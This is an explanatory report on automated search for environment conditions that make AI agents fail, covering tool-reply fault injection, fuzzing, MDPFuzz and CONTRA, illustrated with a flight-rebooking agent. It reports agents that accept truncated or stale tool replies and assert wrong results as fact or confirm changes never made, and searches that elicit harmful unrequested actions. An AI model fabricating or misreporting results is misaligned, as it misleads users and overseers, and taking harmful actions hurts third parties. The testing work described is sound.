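# Automated Search for Environment Conditions That Make AI Agents Fail

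## What a failure search does and the terms it needs

An automated failure search tests AI agents by finding conditions under which they fail. A program repeatedly varies an agent's environment, runs the agent, and checks whether it completed its task. The environment is everything the agent encounters from outside, including tool replies, files on a disk, the layout of a web page, and system settings. The search focuses on ordinary conditions, such as a slow server or an incomplete list.

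An agent is a system that takes actions over several steps to complete a task. A language-model agent consists of a language model, which chooses the actions, and a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that manages its context, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. Other agents learn a task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Researchers developed most of the failure search methods on these agents, in simulated driving and walking.

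These searches are good at producing failures, but it is much harder to tell whether the failures matter in ordinary use or only in a worst case that almost no user will encounter.

### What an average score leaves out

Most evaluations run an agent once on each of a fixed set of tasks, in an unchanging environment, and report the share solved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this share can be the same for an agent that fails on the same few tasks every time and for one that fails at random. Because the environment stays fixed, the share also doesn't show how the agent copes when a database moves or a data format changes. Nor does it show why the agent failed. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing report, which may be missing because the agent couldn't do the computation or because it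 did the computation and stopped before saving the file. These two failures need different repairs.

Environment conditions can greatly affect how often an agent fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four language-model agents 30 multi-step tasks and introduced a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs, using nine kinds of fault. Overall, 17.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate was 6.1% when the database was locked, which produces an error message, and 38.3% when the tool returned a truncated but plausible result. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

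Rabanser and colleagues saw much less damage. They made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, separately changed names and data formats, and found that most of their 15 models scored near the maximum on both tests. The two studies used different models and measures, but the kind of fault probably explains much of the gap. An error message makes a fault obvious, while a list with missing items can look complete. A tester who adds random errors could easily conclude that an agent is robust without trying the incomplete list that makes it fail.

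### An agent that rebooks flights

One example is an agent that rebooks passengers after an airline cancels their flight. It has four tools, which look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking and send an email. The tester controls four conditions in the agent's environment: whether replies arrive late, whether result lists stop early, whether booking records are hours out of date, and whether two passengers on the cancelled flight share a surname.

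The agent fails if it changes the wrong booking or reports a change that it never made. For example, a Ms Okafor asks for a later flight, but the lookup returns only the first of two customers named Okafor. The agent sees a single match and changes the wrong customer's booking. In another case, the call that changes the booking takes too long, the scaffold times out, and the agent emails a confirmation anyway. Agents also modify bookings for simulated customers in τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used.

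### The loop

A search on this agent goes round five steps.

1. Propose an environment configuration, which is one complete setting of everything the tester can vary. For instance: a 20-second delay on every reply, lookup lists of one entry, fresh records, a shared surname.
2. Check the configuration against a set of rules. If no query could ever bring up the right Okafor, the task is impossible and a failure would reveal nothing about the agent.
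3. Run the agent.
4. Judge the run. The procedure that does this is the test oracle. Here it could compare the booking database with the passenger's request and with the email the agent sent.
5. Use the verdict to choose the next configuration, and go back to the start until the budget, the number of real runs the tester can afford, is gone.

Random sampling draws each configuration without using earlier results, and it is the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat. Guided search is the general name for methods that choose configurations using earlier results or a learned predictor.

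Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use the same loop to test an agent that parks a simulated car. A configuration sets the car's starting position and heading, the target among 20 parking spots, and which spots already hold cars. The target spot must be empty, since otherwise no driver could succeed. Before running the agent in a configuration, their tool uses a surrogate, a learned model that takes little compute, to estimate how likely the configuration is to cause a failure.

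An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps each state of the world to an action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. In the parking task, an episode ends when the car parks properly, hits another car or runs out of time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The parking agent receives a penalty at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, a bonus on arrival and a large penalty for a collision. A search can use these graded numbers because a poor return may be a sign that a failure is near. The rebooking agent's oracle gives the search less information, only a pass or a fail.

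For language-model agents, the verdict that steers the search can be a written explanation. Huang and colleagues start from a benchmark task and build a new executable test. They admit the test only if a reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and further checks find no shortcuts or missing requirements. They then run the agent and have a language model explain what went wrong. To see whether the same error returns, they build more tests that keep the suspected cause but change the subject matter, the data or the file format. Across 22 model-scaffold pairings, they built 347 environments and collected 1,244 explained failures.

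Automation is useful because the number of configurations grows quickly. Five delays, four list lengths, four record ages and a surname that is either shared or not make 160 configurations, and a tester could run them all. If delay, list length and record age can differ for each of six tool calls, there are more than 500 billion configurations.

### Configurations and failure rates

In this report, x is one environment configuration. The operational distribution, P, describes how often each configuration occurs in the agent's intended use, so P(x) is the share of real cases with configuration x.

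The same agent in the same configuration can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with sampling randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it, and still found that agents which could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. So each configuration has a failure probability, f(x), the chance that the agent fails when it runs in x. The failure rate, p, is the average of f(x) over the operational distribution:

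p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

The notation is close to that of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), but x in that paper covers only the starting conditions of a run, while x here also includes what the environment does later. Invented figures for the rebooking agent, which ignore delay and record age, show how the quantities are related.

| Configuration | P(x) | f(x) | P(x) · f(x) |
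|---|---|---|---|
| Different surnames, full list | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| Shared surname, full list | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| Different surnames, short list | 0.9% | 10% | 0.090% |
| Shared surname, short list | 0.1% | 80% | 0.080% |
| All use | 100% | | p = 0.367% |

A test set of 100 cases drawn from ordinary use has a 69% chance of containing no failures, in which case the agent would score 100%. A tester who samples at random needs about 3,700 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure caused by a shared surname together with a short list, while a tester who already suspects that combination can test it directly and needs only two runs.

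### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

The two testers are doing different jobs, which Uesato and colleagues call failure search and risk estimation. Failure search aims to produce a failure in as few runs as possible. Their paper shows that if f were known, the fastest strategy would be to run the agent repeatedly in the configuration where f(x) is highest. This choice doesn't depend on P. In the table, the search would choose the shared surname with the short list, even if that combination occurred only once in a billion bookings.

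Estimating risk means estimating p, which depends on all four rows. The combination with the 80% failure rate accounts for only about a fifth of the failures passengers would experience.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) places another task between the two, which is to find the most likely failure. In the survey, each sequence of disturbances either causes a failure or doesn't, and the search looks for the most probable sequence that does. For an agent whose runs vary, the natural counterpart is to find the condition with the largest P(x) · f(x), which in the table is the shared surname with a full list. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why engineers want this. On a road, a failure is almost always reachable, since an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last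 moment, but finding such a crash teaches very little about the driver under test.

Confusing these goals leads to mistakes in both directions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that elicited harmful actions from an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku from up to 72.5% of the starting points in one group of computer tasks. That is a high yield for a search, but it does not estimate p, because language models had written the starting points to make harm more likely and the search then kept refining them. Estimating p from search results requires correcting for how the search chose its configurations.

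An agent may still be unsafe when a search finds no failures. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training. As a rule of thumb, if an agent fails with probability p on each run, a tester needs about 3/p random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A guided search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

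### Ordinary trouble and attacks

A condition is benign if no one in the environment is trying to mislead the agent. Jones and colleagues likewise admit only benign instructions and surroundings. They exclude harmful user requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a stale booking record is benign, but a note in the booking with instructions to refund a stranger is an attack, even if both lead the agent to change the same wrong booking.

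The older literature uses a confusing term for the search program. Corso and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues both call it an "adversary", and it does pick conditions to make the system fail. But Uesato and colleagues let it pick only configurations that the agent's normal environment could produce. Any hostility comes from the tester, who chooses which of these ordinary conditions the agent will face.

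Benign conditions can still be unrealistic. A booking system in which every reply takes exactly 29 seconds and all 200 passengers are called Okafor contains no attack, but it would never occur in practice. A *plausible* configuration is therefore one that contains no attacks and is likely enough under P.

The search by Jones and colleagues differs from most environment searches in two ways. They vary the wording of the user's instruction and leave the environment unchanged. They also exclude plain slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they want to find agents that deliberately pursue a harmful course. For the rebooking agent, a slip does count as a failure, because the stranger loses a seat whether or not the agent acted deliberately.

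### Where the methods come from

Fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random input to see if it breaks, began during a rainstorm. One of the three researchers behind *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) was working from home over a telephone line, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to the commands. The researcher expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed programs. Miller put the idea on a list of projects for a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988. The team then tested 88 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX and could crash or hang between a quarter and a third of them on any version. Their oracle, the rule for deciding whether a program failed, counted only crashes and hangs, so it would pass a rebooking agent that changes the wrong booking without crashing.

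The idea of steering the tests is older, and Cohen, in *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, traces it to a 1976 paper by Spooner and a different Miller. Harman, Jia and Zhang (2015), in *Achievements, Open Problems and Challenges for Search Based Software Testing*, define the field as treating testing as an optimisation problem, in which testers give each test a score and then look for tests that score better. DaimlerChrysler was an early industrial user by the late 1990s, and engineers applied the method to automated braking and parking.

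The use of probabilities in failure search came from aviation. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely sequence of events leading to a near mid-air collision, and reported their findings to the system's developers. Researchers did similar work on self-driving cars. The field now has a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, which treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate techniques.

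Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, applied these ideas to learned agents in 2018. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler and colleagues took fuzzing and a standard search algorithm from software testing and used them to test agents that play Super Mario Bros. For language-model agents, searches vary text and data. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) applies fuzzing to the memory these agents keep between sessions. It changes a query or a stored record and counts a failure when, for instance, the system ranks an outdated version of a record above the updated one.

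## Fuzzing the tool and API responses an agent receives

A language-model agent learns about the outside world mostly through its tools' replies. Changing those replies is one of the easiest ways to vary its environment, and the tester can do it without access to the model. A small program between the agent and its tools intercepts every call and can pass it on, delay it, drop it or rewrite the answer. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it on operating systems and web services.

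### Intercepting a call

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built a program of this kind, MCP-Injector, for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool calls in which a client on the agent's side sends requests to a server that runs the tool. MCP-Injector sits between them and acts as the server to the client and as the client to the server, so neither needs changes. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, picks a fault or none, applies it and logs the result.

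Some of MCP-Injector's faults act before the call reaches the real tool: the program waits, never answers, or makes up an error message. Others let the tool run and then alter its reply. The difference matters for tools that change something. If the program drops the rebooking agent's request to change a booking, the booking stays as it was. If it lets the change go through and drops the reply, the passenger has a new flight but the agent gets no confirmation. MCP-Injector drops calls only before they reach the tool.

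Faults also differ in how long they last. Permanent faults hit every matching call, transient faults hit one call, and intermittent faults come and go. MCP-Injector makes its random choices from a seed, a starting number that yields the same sequence each time, so a tester can repeat a schedule of faults. The seed doesn't fix the agent's behaviour, so if the agent makes its calls in a different order the second time, the same fault lands on a different call.

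Kaynar and colleagues tie each fault to a tool name and, where necessary, part of an argument, and inject it into the first matching call. In 118 of their 2,100 runs, the agent never made the targeted call. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) control more of the run. They record every tool reply in a run without faults, then replay the run with exactly one reply changed. If the agent departs from the recorded run, its new calls go to the live tools. When they repeated 36 scenarios, every verdict was the same, so a difference between the fault-free run and the faulty one very probably comes from the changed reply.

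### Replies that look normal

The changes a tester can make to a reply fall into about seven types.

| Fault | What the rebooking agent might receive |
|---|---|
| Late or missing reply | The flight list arrives after 30 seconds, or never |
| Error message | "Database is locked" in place of the booking |
| Malformed output | A record that breaks off in the middle, which the scaffold can't read |
| Schema change | A field called "last_name" that used to be "surname" |
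| Partial reply | The first of two customers named Okafor |
| Stale data | Seat numbers from six hours ago |
| Wrong value | A complete, valid record with another passenger's booking reference |

The first four usually leave some sign of trouble. Partial, stale and wrong replies can have the right format, arrive on time and carry no error code, and agents handle them much worse. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on twelve fault types, with ten scenarios for each type. Four of the types are attacks, such as instructions planted in a reply. The results for the eight benign types split cleanly into two groups.

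| Fault | Mean passes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 |
| Server error | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 |
| Stale value | 5.0 |
| Two tools disagree | 5.2 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| Empty result, no error | 4.2 |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure along with its year. Three of the five configurations still presented the figure as current.

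Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios in the second group themselves, and they advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, a small 2025 study, supports it. The study tested three OpenAI models on five simple problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill. The agents gave a wrong answer without any warning in 7 of 45 runs when the tool returned an obviously garbled answer, and in 24 of 45 when the tool's answer was only slightly off. Slow tool replies did no harm.

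Kaynar and colleagues describe a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts a faulty reply the first time it sees it and bases the rest of its work on it. Faults meant to cut short or garble a reply fired in 609 of their runs, although 84 of these faults left the reply unchanged. In 554 of the 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once. A denied permission is hard to mistake for data, and in 78.1% of runs with that fault the agent gave no false result, usually because it reported that the data was unavailable. The logs from MCP-Injector also fit this account. Agents made an average of 4.2 faulty calls per run when a tool kept returning errors, but 7.5 when it kept returning wrong values, which suggests that they carried on as if the values were correct.

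The likely reason is that most recovery starts with a signal such as an error message, and a valid reply doesn't trigger a retry. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, its passes on timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to all 10. Retries didn't help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3, because repeating the call returns the same old value.

A silent fault is a fair test only if the agent can detect it, for example from the year beside the census figure. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which the tool reports success but never makes the update, which the agent can discover by rereading the reservation.

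### Actions whose replies go missing

A lost reply is especially hard to handle after an action. If the rebooking agent requests a change and gets no reply, retrying may make the change twice, but not retrying may leave the passenger without a flight.

One remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how well this works. The experiments replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of running a live agent, so they measure the software that carries out the actions, not the model. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. Of these, 4,000 were controls without faults, and the rest tested ten classes of fault, including crashes, lost replies and failed disk writes, at planned points.

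When replies were lost or arrived late, the simpler designs carried out the action more than once in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials all involved changing the status of a case, and the target system rejected the second request because the status had already changed. The full design gave each action a fixed identifier that the target system checked, and it never repeated an action.

Xu then disabled one part of the full design, the step that queries the target after a crash to find out what happened. There were still no repeated actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could no longer determine whether the action had taken place. A tester who counted only repeated actions would have passed this version. The full design was also slow, running at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one.

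### Injecting faults at random

None of the systems described so far searches. Most inject faults that the researchers planned in advance. MCP-Injector picks its faults at random, but it doesn't use the results of one run to choose the faults for the next.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also injects faults at random, but uses a simpler scheme in which every tool call has a set probability of receiving a fault. At the medium setting this probability is 17.5%, which covers timeouts, rate limits (refusals because the caller has sent too many requests), partial replies, schema changes and stale data. The test set has 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting and finding the cheapest flight. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

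The comparison of fault types used 80 runs per type. Agents failed once with timeouts, twice with partial replies and five times with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only four more failures than timeouts, and a gap that large would occur about one time in five even if the two were equally harmful.

The result for partial replies probably doesn't contradict Kaynar and colleagues, who found them the most dangerous fault. A scheduling task in Gupta's set takes about two tool calls, so at a fault rate of 17.5%, about two in three runs would contain no fault. Kaynar and colleagues aimed a fault at a particular call in every run, and many of their tasks ask for a total, which will be wrong if any rows are missing.

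Iannillo and colleagues were more careful in choosing which faults to inject. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and used a language model to classify them. This gave 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration, of which 91% were permanent and 71% were explicit errors. MCP-Injector samples a fault in the same proportions at the first tool call of a run. If the fault is permanent, it also affects every later call.

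They ran 25 tasks on three scaffolds with two open-weight models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. This drop doesn't estimate how agents perform in ordinary use, because the proportions describe which kinds of fault people report, not how often faults occur. Reports also favour persistent faults, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, and they omit wrong values that no one notices. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary. The program has no operator for truncated replies or schema changes, so the study leaves out the fault that caused the most fabrication in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

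The evidence for the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is weaker than the wording suggests. The larger and smaller models kept almost exactly the same estimated share of their fault-free scores. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to +0.37, which is wide given that the two models together kept a share of only about 0.40. The data are compatible with the larger model being much more robust than the smaller one, or much less. The two models also come from one family and had the same short context window, which the larger model filled faster because it wrote more. The study does show that the larger model, six times the size of the smaller one, still lost most of its score.

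### How many schedules there are

Random injection is inefficient when a failure requires two faults together. Suppose a rebooking takes ten tool calls, and each call can have one of the seven faults or none.

- One fault in the run: 10 × 7 = 70 schedules.
- Two faults: 45 pairs of calls × 7 × 7 = 2,205 schedules.
- Any number of faults: 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion schedules.

A tester could run all the single faults in an afternoon and all the pairs over a few days, but the full set of schedules would take about 2,000 years at a minute per run. That estimate assumes one run per schedule, which may not be enough because the same agent can pass one run and fail another under the same conditions.

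Random draws cover even pairs of faults poorly. At Gupta's medium setting, each call has a 3.5% chance of returning a partial reply and a 4.4% chance of timing out. The rebooking agent might fail only when the first lookup returns a partial reply and the booking change then times out, which would happen about once in 650 runs.

Software testers have a standard way to cover pairs in fewer runs. Each schedule sets the condition of all ten calls, so a single run tests one combination of conditions for each of the 45 pairs of calls. Each pair has 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations, so at least 64 runs are necessary, and a known construction covers every combination for every pair in 81.

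Covering so many combinations in 81 runs requires faults in nearly eight of every ten calls, far more than in ordinary use. Early faults can also prevent later ones from being tested. An agent that gives up after an error on the second call never reaches the seventh, so the run doesn't test the pairs that include later calls. Running the 2,205 two-fault schedules takes 27 times as many runs, but each failure has at most two injected causes.

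### Working backwards from a success

Another way to reduce the number of cases to test is to identify which replies the agent needed. This is the idea behind lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro and colleagues introduced in 2015 for distributed systems such as databases. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes it as targeting the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate an outcome.

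The method starts with a successful run. A program works back from the correct outcome and lists everything that outcome depended on, including any alternatives. It then looks for the smallest sets of faults that would cut off every listed route to success, and injects those. If the run now fails, the search has found faults that break the system. If it still succeeds, the system must have used a route that wasn't on the list, such as a retry, so the program adds that route and searches again. It stops when no set of faults within the agreed limit is left to try.

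Suppose the rebooking agent made ten calls, and the change to the right booking depended on four of them: a lookup by surname, a lookup by flight number, the flight search, and the change itself. Losing the search or the change would stop the rebooking, but losing one lookup would not, because both lookups returned the correct booking reference. The sets of calls to fault are therefore the search alone, the change alone, and the two lookups together. With seven fault types for each call, that makes 7 + 7 + 49 = 63 runs.

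None of the agent-testing systems above uses this method, which faces two obstacles. First, its logic suits faults that remove a reply, but it can miss failures caused by a wrong reply. If one lookup returns the wrong reference, the agent may use it even though the other lookup returned the correct one. A single fault is then enough to make the agent fail, and the method would have skipped it. The tester can fix this by also testing a fault in each lookup on its own, which takes 14 more runs.

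The second, harder obstacle is that a language model has every earlier reply in its context, and nothing records which ones it used. In a database, by contrast, a program can trace which messages led to a result. A tester can match the booking reference in the final call to the replies that contained it, but this gives only a guess at the dependencies.

### Changing the request instead of the reply

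All these methods assume that the tool normally works and test what the agent does when it doesn't. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the tool unchanged and varies the user's request to find tools that are faulty or badly described. An agent chooses its tools and fills in their arguments by reading a short written description of each one, so a gap in that description can make a capable agent fail.

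They first tried American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known fuzzer that alters the bytes of an input and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the program. After several hours on an agent tool, it had produced no realistic cases. Users write sentences, and random byte changes almost never turn one sensible sentence into another. Scrambled text may crash a tool, but no user would send it. The mistakes in question are also mistakes of meaning, such as a description that omits a length limit.

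ToolFuzz looks for crashes in two stages. It first fuzzes the tool without an agent, using inputs of the right form, such as addresses. When an input breaks the tool, a language model writes a natural request containing that input, and ToolFuzz gives the request to the agent. For example, one map search tool crashed on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its description.

ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by rewording the same request. For example, the map tool returned ten results for a request for a supermarket near "SJ USA" but none for a grocery store near San Jose. ToolFuzz flags a set of requests if the agent's calls differ, the tool's outputs differ, and a language model judges the answer to be wrong.

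Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 public tools and 35 that they wrote themselves, and compared it with asking a language model directly for troublesome requests. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct crash errors, while two versions of the simpler approach found 38 and 42, but it used only between a ninth and a sixth as many requests. It also flagged 1,156 requests as producing wrong answers. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 622 were real errors and the other 46% were false alarms. The simpler versions found 11 and 15 wrong answers.

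One of the real errors involved PubMed, a database of medical papers. Asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent put "2020" into the search text and got a paper from 2024. PubMed can filter by date, but the tool's description didn't give the format for the filter. Once the researchers added it, the agent got the right papers. Testing only with corrupted replies would have missed this error, because the tool's code worked as intended. *TAI3* also varies the requests, generating realistic tasks from the tools' documentation and then mutating them.

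### Replies that change in response to results

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) comes closest to a real search among the systems that alter tool replies. A language model rewrites user instructions and tool replies according to a written prompt, and the search revises only that prompt. In each round, the search measures how much the rewrites lower the performance of a reference agent, a strong model such as o3, and revises the prompt to lower it further. The task must remain solvable. The benchmark then applies the final prompt, unchanged, to every agent under test.

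This method searches for conditions where f(x), the chance of failure, is high. The conditions only have to leave the task solvable, which is a much weaker requirement than being likely under P. For example, a flight search that lists every fare in a different currency leaves the task solvable, but no airline would run one. The scores therefore measure how agents perform under noise chosen because it causes failures, and a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent will often fail in ordinary use.

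*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) makes less use of feedback. It perturbs tool replies during an agent's training and adjusts the difficulty as training proceeds, but it chooses at random which replies to perturb. *AgentNoiseBench* searches for one prompt to use on all tasks, so it finds a style of noise that does damage in general. It doesn't look for the particular call, or pair of calls, where a fault would make the rebooking agent change the wrong passenger's flight.

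## Search steered by the results of earlier runs

A search can also use feedback on individual configurations. It runs the agent, reads a number from the run, changes the configuration slightly and runs the agent again.

Steering the search requires a number that shows how close each run came to failure, which is difficult to get. Suppose the rebooking agent fails only when lookup lists stop after one entry and two passengers share a surname. A configuration with one-entry lists and different surnames meets one of these conditions, but the agent still passes, as it does when neither is met. A search that uses only pass/fail results can't tell these two cases apart, so until its first failure it does no better than random sampling. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about reinforcement-learning agents, where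 the verdict on an episode doesn't indicate how close the agent came to failing.

### Substitutes for pass and fail

The most common substitute is the agent's reward, which reinforcement-learning environments already compute. But low reward doesn't always mean failure, because an agent can also earn little by being slow. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and how often agents failed safety tests, but among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the least. These results compare different agents. To guide a search, low reward has to predict failure across configurations for a single agent, and that relationship might be stronger or weaker.

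A tester can also directly measure how close a run came to failure, for example by recording the smallest gap between two aircraft during an encounter. The rebooking agent has no obvious equivalent, since it either changes the wrong booking or it doesn't. The tester could count the identity checks the agent skipped, but that only helps find failures the tester already has in mind.

For language-model agents, a second language model can read the record of a run and estimate the probability that the agent failed. The search then uses this probability as a guide. This works without a reward, but it measures how much the record looks like a failure to the second model.

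A search can also look for novelty instead of failure. It keeps any configuration that makes the agent behave in a new way, in the hope that some of the new behaviour will be wrong.

None of these signals accounts for P(x), how often a configuration occurs in real use, and a search for novelty tends to move away from common conditions.

### MDPFuzz

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) guides its search by both reward and novelty. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A configuration in MDPFuzz is a starting state, such as the positions and angles of 100 cars in the driving simulator CARLA. The program never alters a scene midway, because that could produce impossible events, such as a car jumping between two frames.

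The search works as follows.

1. Fill a pool with random starting states. Run the agent from each one and record the total reward and the sequence of states.
2. Measure each starting state's sensitivity. Shift it by a small random amount Δ, run the agent again, and divide the change in reward by the size of the shift: |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖.
3. Pick a starting state from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity. A sensitivity of 6 makes a state three times as likely to come up as a sensitivity of 2.
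4. Mutate it by adding small random noise, and check that a perfect agent could still succeed.
5. Run the agent. If it crashes, save the mutated state as a failure.
6. If it doesn't crash, add the mutated state to the pool when the reward is lower than its parent's or the run passed through unfamiliar states. Measure the new state's sensitivity, which costs at least one more run, and return to step 3.

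The test for unfamiliar states is the most elaborate part. Comparing a new run with every earlier run is slow, taking 157 seconds when the pool holds 3,000 runs. MDPFuzz instead fits Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell curves that are high where earlier runs have often been and low elsewhere. A run of 100 states has too many dimensions for one such model, so the program uses the Markov property to split the run into steps:

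density = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

This needs only two mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, and takes 0.25 seconds however large the pool is. A run counts as new if its density is below a threshold. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the threshold is 0.01 and a run has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps its starting state and updates the mixtures. The update raises the run's density to 0.048. Later runs like it no longer count as new, and MDPFuzz keeps them only if they lower the reward.

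The novelty rule matters most when the reward rule stops making progress. In tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a reward-only version of MDPFuzz stalled after about four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the next eight. However, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program for *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and found that the reward-only version did better in most cases.

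Pang and colleagues ran the search for 12 hours on each of five agents.

| Agent | Mutated configurations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car, trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Car, trained by imitating a driver | 3,167 | 88 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 |
| Group navigation game | 531,200 | 81 |

The first agent crashed in about one of every 21 mutated configurations and the last in about one of every 6,600, although their crash counts look similar. The totals also count starting states rather than causes. A parent that is close to a crash stays in the pool after one of its variants crashes, so it can produce many nearly identical crashes.

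The rule for keeping states works best if the agent does the same thing every time. If a mutation has no effect but the reward varies by chance, the second run will score lower than the first about half the time, and the useless mutation will then go into the pool. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* points out that the driving and walking simulators contain randomness. The problem is likely to be worse for language-model agents, which can pass on one run and fail on another in the same configuration. Repeating each run would help, but it would use up the budget.

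MDPFuzz always makes small mutations, whereas CanTest, a tool for testing agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building, adjusts their size. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes how CanTest gives each test a feedback score and is more likely to select tests with high scores. CanTest tends to make small changes to these tests, since they are probably close to a failure already, and makes larger changes to tests with low scores.

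### Starting from the edge of a dead end

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* finds dangerous situations before the agent under test runs. A search program plays a level of Super Mario Bros. by trying one action after another and backing up whenever it loses a life or has no actions left to try. Because the same action can have different results, the program repeats each action. If the rarest result has a 10% chance, 22 repeats give a 90% chance of seeing it.

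This produces one complete route through the level and its boundary states, which are points where success is still possible but a wrong move can make failure certain. To test an agent, the program replays the route up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play the next 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of these tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. Starting the agent slightly before or after a boundary state revealed more failures.

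The program then fuzzes the successful route, breeding variations of it over 50 generations by inserting, removing or changing actions or by joining parts of two routes. Variations score well if they visit new states and earn a high reward, with the most weight on new states. The program uses the best variation from each generation to put the agent into many different situations, and compares the agent's reward from there with what the variation earned. If the agent does much worse, the situation can't have been impossible, because the variation did better.

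The search took a few minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, compared with several days on a computing cluster to train the agents. A tester can also reuse the situations for any agent that plays the same level. But the 38% is an average over situations that the search picked because they were dangerous, and a good agent might rarely reach them on its own.

The method could work for the rebooking agent if the tester can save and restore the booking system's state. A boundary state would be the one just before the agent gives up a passenger's old seat, when the right flight still has one seat left.

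### CONTRA

Language-model agents often have no reward to follow, so *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) uses a judge's confidence instead. It tests personal assistants modelled on OpenClaw, an agent that can work through its user's emails, messages and files. Text files describe each assistant's values, user, memories and recurring chores. The user can also install skills, files that explain how to use an outside service.

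Each search starts with one skill and one harmful target action, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. It looks for benign settings under which the agent takes that action without being told to. The settings files are part of the scaffold, but the same kind of search could vary tool replies or stored records.

1. Start an archive with the default files and an ordinary task unrelated to the target action.
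2. Sample a configuration from the archive.
3. Ask a language model to suggest realistic changes that might lead to the target action. Smaller models then write the new files. This gives five variants, each with one changed file.
4. Run the agent on each variant with simulated tools, which are short programs or language models that imitate the real service. Another model plays the user and can answer questions or refuse permission. If the task or the list of regular chores changes, a further model redesigns the tools so that the task remains solvable.
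5. Give the full record to a judge, which decides whether the target action happened and rates the run's safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest.
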